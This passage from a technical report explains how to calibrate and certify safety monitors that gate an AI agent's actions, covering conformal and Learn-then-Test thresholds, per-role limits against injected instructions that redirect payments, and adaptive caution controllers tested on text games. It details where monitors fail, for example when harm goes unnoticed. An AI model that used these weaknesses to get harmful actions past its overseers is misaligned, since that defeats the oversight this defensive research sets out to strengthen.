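A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is lower. For 95% confidence overall, the builder can divide the remaining 5% by the number of candidates. A candidate passes if its p-value is at or below the result. The builder then uses the most permissive threshold that passes, or escalates everything if none does. Alternatively, the builder can start from the most cautious threshold and loosen it step by step until one fails. Each test can then use the full 5% because the order is fixed in advance.

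Learn-then-Test can choose between prompts for a monitor as well as between thresholds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) used it to keep only the prompts with a certified rate of missed attacks below the limit, then picked the one that let through the most harmless inputs.

The guarantee is easy to lose in the implementation. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove a result of this kind for thresholds fixed in advance, with the permitted failure probability divided among them. But the proof does not cover their printed algorithm, which tries every score in the sample as a threshold and gives each one the full failure probability.

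### Errors among all actions and among allowed actions

An error rate depends on what the builder divides by. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that accepts 10 of 100 answers, and 2 of those 10 are wrong. The errors are 2% of all traffic but 20% of the accepted answers.

These two rates are nearly equal for the company because its gate allows most actions. The corrected gate allows 47.5 harmful actions a day, which is 0.0475% of all traffic and 0.05% of allowed actions.

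The error rate among allowed actions is harder to limit than the share of all traffic that is both harmful and allowed. Loosening the threshold can only add to the number of harmful actions allowed, but it can lower their share of allowed actions if the newly allowed ones are mostly harmless. Conformal risk control therefore does not apply directly. In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) proposed picking the most permissive threshold at which the held-out sample has at least one error fewer than the limit would permit. They stated that this keeps the error rate among accepted answers below the limit.

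Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the claim is false. They constructed a case with 25 held-out examples and a limit of 20% in which the true rate is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it means the rule lacks the guarantee that its builders would rely on.

In a more extreme example from the same paper, a model is wrong 40% of the time whatever its score, and the limit is again 20%. The procedure tests the model on 20 examples and rejects all traffic unless every answer is correct. All 20 are correct about once in 27,000 attempts, and if a final check also passes, the procedure accepts everything. Averaged over all attempts, less than 0.002% of the traffic is both accepted and wrong, but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is twice the limit.

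Learn-then-Test can limit the error rate among allowed actions because it tests each threshold separately. It would still sometimes certify the bad model in this example. Its 95% confidence means that at most 5% of samples lead to a bad threshold, but more than 5% of the certificates it issues could be wrong. If a builder tests many poor monitors and deploys the one that passes, that monitor may well have passed by chance.

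The methods give the following guarantees, with the last column showing the fewest examples that could support a limit of 1%.

| Method | What it limits | What the limit averages over | Examples |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Split conformal prediction | Share of sets without the true label | All actions and possible held-out samples | 99 |
| Harmful examples only | Share of harmful actions allowed | Harmful actions and possible held-out samples | 99 harmful |
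| Conformal risk control, losses from 0 to 1 | Expected loss per action | All actions and possible held-out samples | 99 |
| Learn-then-Test, 95% confidence | For example, share of allowed actions that are harmful | Future allowed actions, for at least 95% of held-out samples | 299 allowed |

None of these is a guarantee about a single action, and all of them can fail if the traffic changes after the builder sets the threshold. (Some conformal rules keep updating the threshold during use.)

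Limiting the average risk of allowed actions doesn't limit the risk of each one. The company should allow an action only if its probability of harm is below 1%. If it certified only that at most 1% of all allowed actions were harmful, its gate could allow everything that scores below 0.8. That would include 140 harmful actions among 99,900, or 0.14%, because the many safe actions would lower the average despite the risky ones. The company therefore has to test each score range separately here too.

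### How many labels a certificate takes

If none of n allowed examples turns out to be harmful, the builder can certify a limit of α with 95% confidence when

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of finding no harmful examples if the true rate were exactly α. For α = 1%, this takes 299 examples. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995, the figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives for errors in automatically processed documents. (The earlier requirement of 381 harmless labels came from the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is stricter.)

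The gate is again more cautious when it has little evidence. If it has only 298 harmless examples of a new kind of action, it has to escalate every action of that kind.

Testing more thresholds adds little to the number of labelled examples needed. The table shows how many error-free examples the builder needs when dividing the 5% equally among the candidate thresholds.

| Limit | One threshold | Ten thresholds |
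|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

*ShiftGuard* (2026) calculates that, for a set of image-classification rules, having 315 candidates raises the number of labelled examples required for a 5% limit only from 59 to 171.

These are minimum figures, because the builder needs more examples if the gate makes even one error. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many examples give a good chance of getting a certificate. For a given sample size, they find the largest number of errors that would still pass, then the probability that a gate with a known true error rate makes no more errors than that.

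In their main example, the limit is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and the builder wants an 80% chance of passing. Certifying one group, such as a single tool, takes 179 examples that the gate would decide automatically. For certificates for fifty groups to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each group needs 450 such examples, or 22,500 in total.

The gap between the true rate and the limit matters far more. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples, or about 670,000 in total. The sample then has to distinguish 9% from 10%, and the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that gap.

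The true rate of harmful actions in the company's lowest score range is 0.05%. A sample of 299 labelled actions would have an 86% chance of containing no harmful ones, which would certify a limit of 1%. A sample of 2,995 would have only a 22% chance of certifying a limit of 0.1%, and the company would need about 19,400 labels to raise that chance to 80%. Its current labels, with 1 harmful action in 2,000, certify a limit of 0.24%, which is too high to show that these actions are safer than the traffic as a whole.

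Priye and colleagues also calculated how much traffic real systems could decide automatically under such certificates. A gate on the tool calls of Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, could decide every call when the required accuracy was 70%, but almost none at 90%. A gate for online comments still decided most cases at 90% because its classifier was better. No statistical method would have let the first gate decide many calls at 90%, because the model made too many mistakes.

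### Separate limits for separate roles

An overall error limit can hold even when the gate has a higher error rate on the cases that matter most. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studied models that check surgical videos for the "critical view of safety", a view of the anatomy that surgeons should obtain before cutting during gallbladder removal. With the limit at 10%, the models wrongly confirmed the view about 10% of the time overall, but 17% to 21% of the time in videos that experts disagreed about. Guaranteeing the limit with high probability barely helped, because the guarantee still applied to the average. Counting errors on disputed videos 5 or 11 times as heavily left the error rate on those videos at 16% to 19%. Certifying a separate limit for disputed videos controlled that rate, but for one model the share of valid views confirmed in time fell from 33% to 11%.

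*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content, and uses conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each role. For example, suppose an agent reads an email to pay an invoice, and the email contains hidden text meant to redirect the payment. The email may supply the wording of a reply, but it should not determine which account receives the money.

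An overall limit is weak for rare roles because all the errors could fall on one of them. If a role makes up a share p of all arguments, an overall limit of α guarantees only that the role's error rate is at most α/p. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in the tests, so an overall limit of 1% would permit them an error rate of about 8%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool outputs, a gate with an overall limit of 10% had an overall error rate of 2.9% but allowed every attacked target.

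Separate thresholds for each role worked much better. With a 1% limit on targets, the error rate was between 0% and 0.3% for all six language models tested. But the gate also interfered with many harmless arguments. In the main comparison, agents under the separate limits completed 9.9% of their tasks when the gate rejected every suspicious call, compared with 27.4% under an overall limit and 35.1% with no defence. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones raised the 9.9% to 25.2%. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so these figures leave out anything an agent might have done to recover after a rejection.

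The tests also show how a poor monitor leads to more caution without anyone measuring its calibration. The score compares an argument's similarity to untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. When the attacker's exact wording no longer appeared in the text, one version ranked attacked arguments above harmless ones only 39% of the time, worse than chance. With thresholds set on new labels, the gate still kept the error rate for targets at 0.04%, but it interfered with 84% of harmless arguments. A score that ranked attacked arguments higher 76% of the time reduced this to 38%, but it used information that a deployed system wouldn't have.

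Setting a separate limit for each role requires enough labelled examples of that role. With n examples, conformal risk control can support a limit no lower than 1/(n + 1). Each model had between 145 and 531 targets, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 credentials, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands. The 1% guarantee then applies only to the pool, and credentials could in principle have a much higher error rate. Even all 91 credentials from the six models would support only a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence.

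The same reason for merging groups applies in other systems. Priye and colleagues found that the best possible groupings would let a gate decide 16 percentage points more of the traffic than balancing the number of examples per group. The gain fell to 0.5 points when they estimated the best grouping from limited labels, and rose to 6 when they used separate labels to choose between groupings. The certificates also became less informative, since a merged group could combine things an operator would want to keep apart. The company might get a certificate sooner by merging password handling with file reading, but it would learn very little about password handling.

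These limits by role also depend on how common attacks are. The published error rate divides by all arguments in a role, and attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the arguments in the tests. In the company's traffic, where 0.2% of actions are harmful, a gate could meet such a 1% limit by allowing everything. The company would need the alternative that Rahman and colleagues describe, which uses only attacked arguments and has a limit that does not change with the frequency of attacks.

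### Whole runs instead of single actions

A thousand labelled actions may contain much less evidence than they seem to, because an agent's actions come in runs, and actions within a run tend to resemble each other. An action can also affect later ones in the run, because escalating it changes what the agent does next.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) encountered this problem in *ConfGuard* with an agent that schedules jet engine maintenance. A predictor estimates each engine's remaining life from the last 30 cycles of sensor readings. The monitor compares the estimate with earlier ones for the same engine and escalates if the change is physically implausible, for example if the remaining life appears to have increased. The aim was to escalate no more than 5% of readings from engines that nobody had tampered with.

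The researchers first set the threshold as if each 30-cycle window were a separate example. The monitor then escalated 14% of the clean windows in the test data, almost three times the target. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable. The monitor also compares new estimates only with those it has accepted. If it rejects a genuine change, it is left comparing new estimates with outdated ones, and may reject the following windows too.

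They solved this by treating each engine's whole history as one example. For each candidate threshold, they ran the monitor over the full history of every held-out engine and recorded the share of windows it escalated, which they used as the loss in conformal risk control. With the resulting threshold, the monitor escalated 2.7% of clean windows, within the 5% limit. The proof requires engines to be exchangeable with each other but needs no assumption about the windows within an engine.

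This guarantee covers only the false alarm rate averaged over engines. It doesn't limit the number of attacks that the monitor misses, and the monitor could escalate far more than 5% of the windows for one unusual engine. Unlike before, a lack of data makes the gate less cautious. A 5% limit needs at least 19 engines, and with fewer, the method chooses a threshold at which the monitor never escalates. Whether a lack of data makes a gate more cautious therefore depends on which error the builder chose to limit.

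The company could use the same approach to limit missed harm by treating each agent session as one example. A session would count as an error if the gate allowed any harmful action in it. To limit errors to 1% of sessions that contain harm, the company would need at least 99 such sessions. A session in which an agent issued 99 harmful commands would count as only one example.

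## Adjusting caution from mistakes seen in operation

A threshold set from held-out labels stays fixed until someone collects more labels. The company could instead adjust the gate continually, making it more cautious whenever it turns out to have allowed a harmful action and slightly less cautious after every harmless one. This doesn't require an estimate of the monitor's calibration error. If the scores near the cut-off are too low, harmful actions get through, and the gate becomes more cautious until fewer do.

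### Two update rules

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a rule of this kind for conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of plausible labels. The ordinary method permits a fixed share of errors, α. Adaptive conformal inference replaces it with a working level, α_t, that changes after every item:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

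Here err_t is 1 if the latest set lacked the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error lowers the working level, which makes later sets larger, so a gate that escalates whenever both labels are plausible will usually escalate more. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and each correct set raises it by 0.0005.

The working level can't drift far. Once it falls below zero, every set contains all the labels and can't be wrong, so the level rises again. Once it goes above 1, every set is empty and therefore wrong, so it falls. Because the total movement is limited, the share of errors after T items must be within

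$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target. This holds for any sequence of data, even if the items aren't exchangeable. But it can take a long time to mean much. With the settings above and a start at 10%, the limit is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 items to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea directly to decisions. Let λ be the level of caution, ℓ_t the loss from the latest decision on a scale from 0 to 1, α the target for the average loss, and η the step size. The update is

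$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

(The paper mostly uses the opposite sign, so that a lower λ means more caution.) Suppose the target is 1%, the step size is 0.1, and a harmful step has a loss of 1. Each harmful step then raises caution by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and each safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. It takes 99 safe steps to cancel one harmful step, so caution holds steady when one step in 100 is harmful.

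### When more caution makes the gate safe

The update works only if a sufficiently cautious gate prevents harm. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decision rules "eventually safe" if some level of caution, kept up for K steps, brings the average loss over those steps down to an acceptable level. K can be more than 1 because caution may take time to work. A robot heading towards a pedestrian, for example, may need several steps to change course.

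Suppose the company's gate allows an action only if its corrected score is below 0.01 × (1 − λ). When λ is 0, the cut-off is the usual 0.01. When λ is 1, the cut-off is 0, so the gate escalates everything. If the reviewer is perfect, no harmful action gets through when λ is 1, and the condition holds with K = 1.

A reviewer who misses half of the harmful actions would let 100 of them through each day even if the gate escalated everything. If the company's target were 50 a day, no level of caution could meet it, so caution would rise without limit and reviewers would have to check all 100,000 actions every day. The extra work might also make them worse at catching harmful actions, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen.

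### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this update to let several weak monitors restrain a stronger AI agent. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent considers several actions and gives each one a utility, U. One of the actions is a safe default, a₀, such as doing nothing or asking the user. A group of overseers, which can be small language models or any other scoring rules, also score every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default:

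$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|$$

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), choosing the default if there is a tie.

Suppose the agent from the first section rates deleting the shared branches 8 and asking the user 5. Three overseers score deleting 3, 4 and 9, and asking 9, 8 and 9. The penalty for deleting is the sum of the differences between these scores, 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, so the agent deletes the branches if λ is below 0.3 and asks otherwise. The penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers consider safer than the default also gets a penalty.

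After each step, the system updates λ with the rule above. Overman and Bayati assume that the default is never harmful and that every other action has a penalty above zero. If there are finitely many situations and actions, some level of caution, $\bar\lambda$, is then high enough for the default to win every time. They prove that, with steps numbered from 0, the average loss up to step t is at most

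$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the starting level. If the safe level is 1, the starting level is 0 and the step size is 0.1, the second term is 11/(t + 1). It is still about 0.011 after 1,000 steps, so a controller with a 1% target guarantees only that no more than about 2.1% of those steps are harmful.

The system can cause up to 11 harmful outcomes beyond what the target allows, however long it runs. This happens in a simple example from the paper, where the agent prefers a harmful action until caution reaches 1, so its first 11 actions are all harmful. Starting at full caution reduces the maximum excess from 11 to 1, but the agent then has to take the default more often at first. With a 1% target, caution needs 1,000 safe steps to fall from 1 to 0.

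The basic update also lets λ fall below zero, which would make the system reward actions for differing from the default. After 10,000 safe steps with a 1% target, λ could be as low as −10, and it would take about 100 harmful actions to bring it back to zero. The simplest fix is to stop λ at zero. The guarantee still holds, and with the values above it becomes stricter because any n consecutive steps can contain at most 0.01n + 11 harmful outcomes.

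### Why poorer overseers lead to more caution

If the overseers' scores for deleting and asking differed by only 1 in total, λ would have to reach 3 instead of 0.3 before the agent asked. Overman and Bayati give a general version of this result. Let B be the largest utility advantage that any action has over the default, and let κ be the smallest penalty for any harmful action. A caution level of B/κ is then enough to prevent harm. If the overseers' errors add up to at most σ, they can shrink the penalty by up to 2σ, and the level rises to

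$$\frac{B}{\kappa - 2\sigma}$$

In the branch example, B is 3 and κ is 10. Errors adding up to 4 would raise the required caution from 0.3 to 1.5, and errors adding up to 5 could remove the penalty. If the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default, no amount of caution will stop it.

If the overseers are poor, harmful actions keep getting through, so λ keeps rising until those actions stop or become rare enough. The method depends on how well the overseers separate harmful actions from the default, and their scores don't need to be calibrated. For example, if an overseer scores everything 2 points too high, the error cancels out of the penalty.

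The extra caution also affects harmless actions, because λ multiplies every penalty. Reaching a higher λ also takes more harmful outcomes. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the guarantee allows 4 extra harmful outcomes when the safe level is 0.3, and 31 when it is 3.

### Tests on text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures labeled for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how much each available choice would help win the game. Five overseers, all using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same choices for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the choice with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. Caution started at 0, the step size was 0.1, and each policy played each game ten times for 100 steps.

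| Policy | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target cut violations by about 40% without lowering the reward. The 5% target removed most of the benefit of a capable agent, since the reward was only slightly higher than for always taking the default. In *Pendragon Rising*, even the loosest target reduced the reward by 21%. Stricter targets also led to more caution. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the highest λ averaged 0.49 for the 15% target and 0.82 for the 5% target.

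Both 5% runs ended slightly above their target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the runs being short. In their separate software test, the measured rates were within four percentage points of targets ranging from 1% to 25%.

The close match between rates and targets is weaker evidence of good overseers than it looks, because the update nearly guarantees it. Summing the updates shows that the average loss minus the target equals the total change in λ divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. If λ stays within a fixed range, the average loss must therefore approach the target as the number of steps grows. Even overseers that scored actions at random could achieve this, as long as enough caution still led to the default. The reward is better evidence of the overseers' quality.

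The games also gave the controller ideal feedback. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations, and these labels determined the default and the loss. The controller therefore learned about every labelled violation immediately, and its default was safe by construction.

### What a long-run average allows

Serious accidents can happen even when the average loss is low. Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using one video of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size, the robot kept an average distance of 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With three larger step sizes, it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that ignored people also collided, even though its average distance was 4.1 metres.

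The controller can also reach the right average by being too strict half the time and too lenient the other half. Suppose the company sets a target of 0.05%, or 50 harmful actions allowed a day, slightly above the 47.5 its corrected gate allows now. Suppose also that the number of harmful actions in the lowest score range then doubles to 95 a day. The controller raises caution until λ reaches 0.95, where the cut-off falls to 0.0005 and the gate starts to escalate every action in that range. Because no harmful actions then get through, λ soon falls and the gate allows the whole range again.

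To let through an average of 50 harmful actions a day, the gate would have to allow about 53% of the actions in the range and escalate the rest. Reviewers would check about 45,000 more actions a day, at a cost of 45,000, to prevent 45 harmful ones that would have cost 4,500. The gate should not have become more cautious, because 95 harmful actions in 95,000 is a tenth of the rate at which escalating becomes worthwhile. The controller adjusts the gate to meet whatever target the builder sets, so a target chosen without considering the costs can make the gate much too strict.

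In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss this kind of swinging as a criticism of their original method. They propose running several copies with different step sizes and favouring the ones that have recently done best. For the company, ten harmful actions in quick succession would close the lowest range with a step size of 0.1, but it would take about 95 with a step size of 0.01. Jun and Ohn (2026) say in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* that too small a step slows adaptation and too large a step can make the error rate unstable. Their method adapts faster by recalculating past prediction errors whenever new data arrive, but it relies on a type of regression model that can be updated with little computation, so it wouldn't carry over directly to a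 guard model.

A more basic problem is that the gate responds only after harm has occurred, whatever the step size. If it allows a command that leaks a password, becoming more cautious afterwards doesn't make the password secret again. Even a target of one harmful action in a million would allow one every ten days at this company. That is too often if a single action could delete the only copy of a customer database. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

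Giving catastrophes a larger loss doesn't help much either, because the scale stops at 1. Suppose the company assigns a loss of 1 to its worst possible outcome and 0.0001 to an ordinary harmful action. With a target average loss of 0.0005, the gate would become less cautious after an ordinary harmful action, because the loss is below the target, and would react strongly only after the catastrophe.

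### Late and incorrect reports

All of this assumes that someone tells the controller what happened after each decision. If reports can arrive up to D steps late, Overman and Bayati show that the bound gains an extra D/(t + 1), which eventually disappears. For a company with 100,000 actions a day, a one-day delay makes D equal to 100,000. In the worst case, the extra term would take about 2,000 days to fall to 0.05%. The actual harm would be much smaller, because only about 200 actions a day are harmful, but the guarantee would be almost useless to the company until then.

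Overman and Bayati also prove a result for noisy reports. If the errors average to zero for every action, then with probability at least 1 − δ they add no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{t+1}}$$

to the bound, where σ measures the size of the noise. With σ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this is about 0.012 after 10,000 steps, and it keeps shrinking.

This result doesn't apply to reports that only state whether an action was harmful. A harmful action can only be misreported as harmless, and a harmless one as harmful, so the errors for a given action can't average to zero unless they never happen. For errors that don't average to zero, the paper's bound adds the largest possible error at every step. Missing a harmful action changes its reported loss from 1 to 0, so the bound adds 1 at every step and no longer rules out anything.

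Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study yes-or-no reports directly. In their analysis, false alarms and missed errors offset each other if they are equally common. Otherwise, the imbalance adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink with time. When they randomly flipped reports in an image-classification test, the method became far too cautious, because most of its predictions were correct and so most of the flipped reports were false alarms.

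False alarms would be a serious problem for the company because harm is rare. If people wrongly reported 1% of the harmless actions that the gate allowed, the controller would receive about 950 false reports a day from the lowest score range. To bring the total down to its target of 50, it would have to escalate about 95% of that range.

### When nobody notices the harm

Missed harm has the opposite effect. Suppose the target is 1% and people notice only one harmful outcome in ten. In 100 steps with 10 harmful outcomes, people notice one, and the controller raises λ by 0.099. It counts the other 99 steps as safe, including the nine with unnoticed harm, and lowers λ by 0.001 for each, so caution ends up where it started. The controller is therefore stable at a true rate of 10%, ten times its target, even though the recorded rate is exactly 1%.

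In general, if people notice a share r of harmful outcomes, the true rate settles at α/r, provided the traffic contains that much harm. The company's target of 50 harmful actions a day would in effect become 500. Its traffic contains only 200 a day, so λ would stay at its minimum. The gate wouldn't become lastingly more cautious unless the number of harmful actions it allowed each day grew more than tenfold from the current 47.5.

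If the company knew r, it could multiply its target by r and aim for 5 reported actions a day instead of 50. But r is hard to estimate and probably differs between kinds of harm. People soon notice a deleted folder, but they may never notice that an agent copied a password to the wrong place. The controller would then restrict actions that cause visible harm more tightly than those that cause hidden harm.

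The underlying mistake is to treat a lack of feedback as proof of safety. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that an error exists at every step whether or not anyone observes it, and extends the update to cases where the true outcome is only sometimes available. The version in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) makes no change after a step whose outcome is unknown. When the outcome is known, it divides the step size by the probability of observing an outcome.

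Suppose someone checks a random tenth of the company's decisions. With a 1% target, each harmful outcome found raises λ by 0.99, each harmless one lowers it by 0.01, and unchecked decisions leave it alone. If 10 of 100 decisions are harmful, a typical sample has one harmful and nine harmless outcomes, so λ rises by 0.90. Checking all 100 would raise it by 9.0. Dividing each change by the one-in-ten chance of a check corrects for this difference on average. This correction requires knowing how likely each outcome was to be observed, which ordinary incident reports can't provide.

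*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that needs less information from each report. It adjusts the threshold for when a language model should answer rather than say "I don't know", using only users' thumbs up or down on each answer. It aims to keep the error rate among the answers given below a target. The method uses each rating to evaluate every threshold at which the model would have answered. The guaranteed limit on how far the error rate can exceed the target shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, even if someone chooses the questions to cause errors. However, the method needs a rating for every answer the model gives.

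A monitoring gate may get no such ratings for the actions it allows. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) uses safety monitoring of language models as an example of this problem. Reviewers can label the items that a monitor escalates, but they might never check its automatic decisions unless the system also sends some items for review at random. The company would learn most about the 5,000 actions its gate escalates each day and least about the 95,000 it allows, which include every harmful action the gate misses.

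## What a change in the inputs does to calibration and abstention

The company bases its corrections, margins and thresholds on the errors its monitor made on past traffic, so they all depend on future traffic being similar. Because the company rarely checks the 95,000 actions that the gate allows each day, it could keep using outdated error measurements for a long time without noticing. How much that matters depends on what has changed.

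### Three changes and one event that can cause them all

Agents may start taking different actions without any change in how harmful a given action is. Researchers call this covariate shift. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that now has to recognise paintings of cats.

The company could have this problem even if every action were familiar. In an earlier example, 500 of the 3,000 actions that score between 0.002 and 0.01 change files on a shared server. Of those 500, 8% are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the other 2,500. If agents start using the shared server three times as often, the range will contain 125 harmful actions out of 4,000. The chance that an action in this range is harmful rises from 1.5% to 3.1%, although neither kind of action has become more dangerous and the monitor is the same.

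The base rate of harmful actions can also change. For example, attackers might plant malicious instructions in more of the web pages that agents read. Harmful actions would then be more common but look the same as before.

The third possibility is that the relation between input and harm changes. If the company moves customer records to a server that used to hold only test files, a previously harmless delete command becomes harmful. A monitor that receives only the command will give it the same score as before.

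A company can cause all three changes at once by replacing the AI agent it monitors. A new agent writes different commands, makes harmful mistakes more or less often, and may do harm through actions that used to be safe. Calibration error can change a lot as a result, as Llama Guard's very different ECEs on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed. Because the error depends on both the monitor and the agent, a new agent requires a new measurement even if the monitor hasn't changed.

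### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in the base rate is the easiest to correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is harmful are the odds for traffic in general multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the action's score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

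where p and p′ are the old and new probabilities of harm, and π and π′ are the old and new base rates. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to fast decision models, lists this as label prior correction.

If harm rises from 0.2% to 1% of the company's traffic, the odds that any given action is harmful rise by a factor of about 5.04. An action with a calibrated score of 0.005 then has a probability of harm of about 0.025, so the gate was right to allow it before but should now escalate it. The company could get the same result by keeping the old scores and lowering its cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.002 and from 0.8 to about 0.44.

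The table applies the formula to the company's four ranges, starting from the corrected probabilities.

| Raw score | Old probability | New probability | Harmful a day, old | Harmful a day, new | Best decision now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Below 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 47.5 | 237.5 | Allow |
| 0.002 to 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 45 | 225 | Escalate |
| 0.01 to 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.114 | 47.5 | 237.5 | Escalate |
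| Above 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 60 | 300 | Block |

Only the decision for the top range changes. The gate should now block it, because blocking costs about 198 a day and reviewing costs 340. The gate should still allow the lowest range, even though five times as much harm gets through there as before. Those misses cost 23,750 a day, but reviewing the whole range would cost about 94,400. Reviewing it would be worthwhile only if the base rate reached about 3.9%.

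The company is partly lucky here, because its earlier correction already made the gate escalate the second range. If the raw scores in that range had been accurate, the gate would have correctly allowed those actions before the change. After the change, it would have let through 75 harmful actions a day at a cost of 7,500, while reviewing the range would have cost about 3,000.

The formula is valid only if the old probabilities were right for the old traffic, because it carries any error in them over to the new ones. The company also needs the new base rate, though a rough estimate may be enough. If the company labels 1,000 random actions and finds 10 harmful ones, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. An old score of 0.005 would then mean a probability between 0.014 and 0.045, and the gate should escalate at either end of that range.

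The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor must give harmful actions, as a group, the same mix of scores as before, and do the same for harmless ones. This is often doubtful, because harm usually rises for a reason, such as a new kind of attack, and the monitor may score the new attacks quite differently from the old accidents.

The same condition limits attempts to estimate the base rate without labels. Roitman's glossary includes one such technique, the Saerens–Latinne–Decaestecker method. It averages the scores on new traffic, treats the average as the new base rate, corrects every score to match, and repeats until the average stops changing. On the company's new traffic, it would estimate 0.35%, then 0.50%, then 0.63%, and eventually 1%.

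But suppose the base rate had stayed the same and agents had started using a new, harmless command 240 times a day, which the monitor scored above 0.8. The first estimate would be 0.34%, almost the same as before. The method would raise every score, but only those in the top range need to change, and they are now too high. As described earlier, Jev's verdicts got worse when Guo and colleagues tried to correct its scores with base rates estimated from the scores alone.

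Some conformal limits still hold when only the base rate changes. A cut-off that limits the share of harmful actions that are allowed depends only on the scores harmful actions receive, so it remains valid if there are five times as many harmful actions. A limit on the share of all traffic that is both harmful and allowed no longer holds, because that share rises from 0.05% to 0.24% in the company's lowest range.

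### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that may decline to answer could, in principle, handle unfamiliar inputs by declining them. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, proposed the first general framework for studying this. It covers errors on ordinary inputs, on inputs that look different but have familiar labels, and on inputs whose true label is not among the classifier's labels. (They call the last case "label shift", a term other papers use for a change in the base rate.) They measure coverage and selective risk on the mix of inputs the classifier receives in use, rather than on inputs like its training data.

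Liang and colleagues argue that this is a better goal than detecting unfamiliar inputs. Even a perfect detector would let through the classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs and reject unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right. The company would have the same two problems if it escalated every new kind of command and trusted the monitor on all the others.

They recommend deciding which inputs to decline using scores based on the classifier's raw outputs, such as the gap between the two highest, instead of the probabilities computed from them. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found that a similar change can help a great deal. They tested 84 image classifiers, one of which could not get its error rate below 5% however many images it declined. After they rescaled its raw outputs and used the highest as the confidence score, it reached an error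 rate of 2% while classifying 55% of the images. The improvements held when the images changed.

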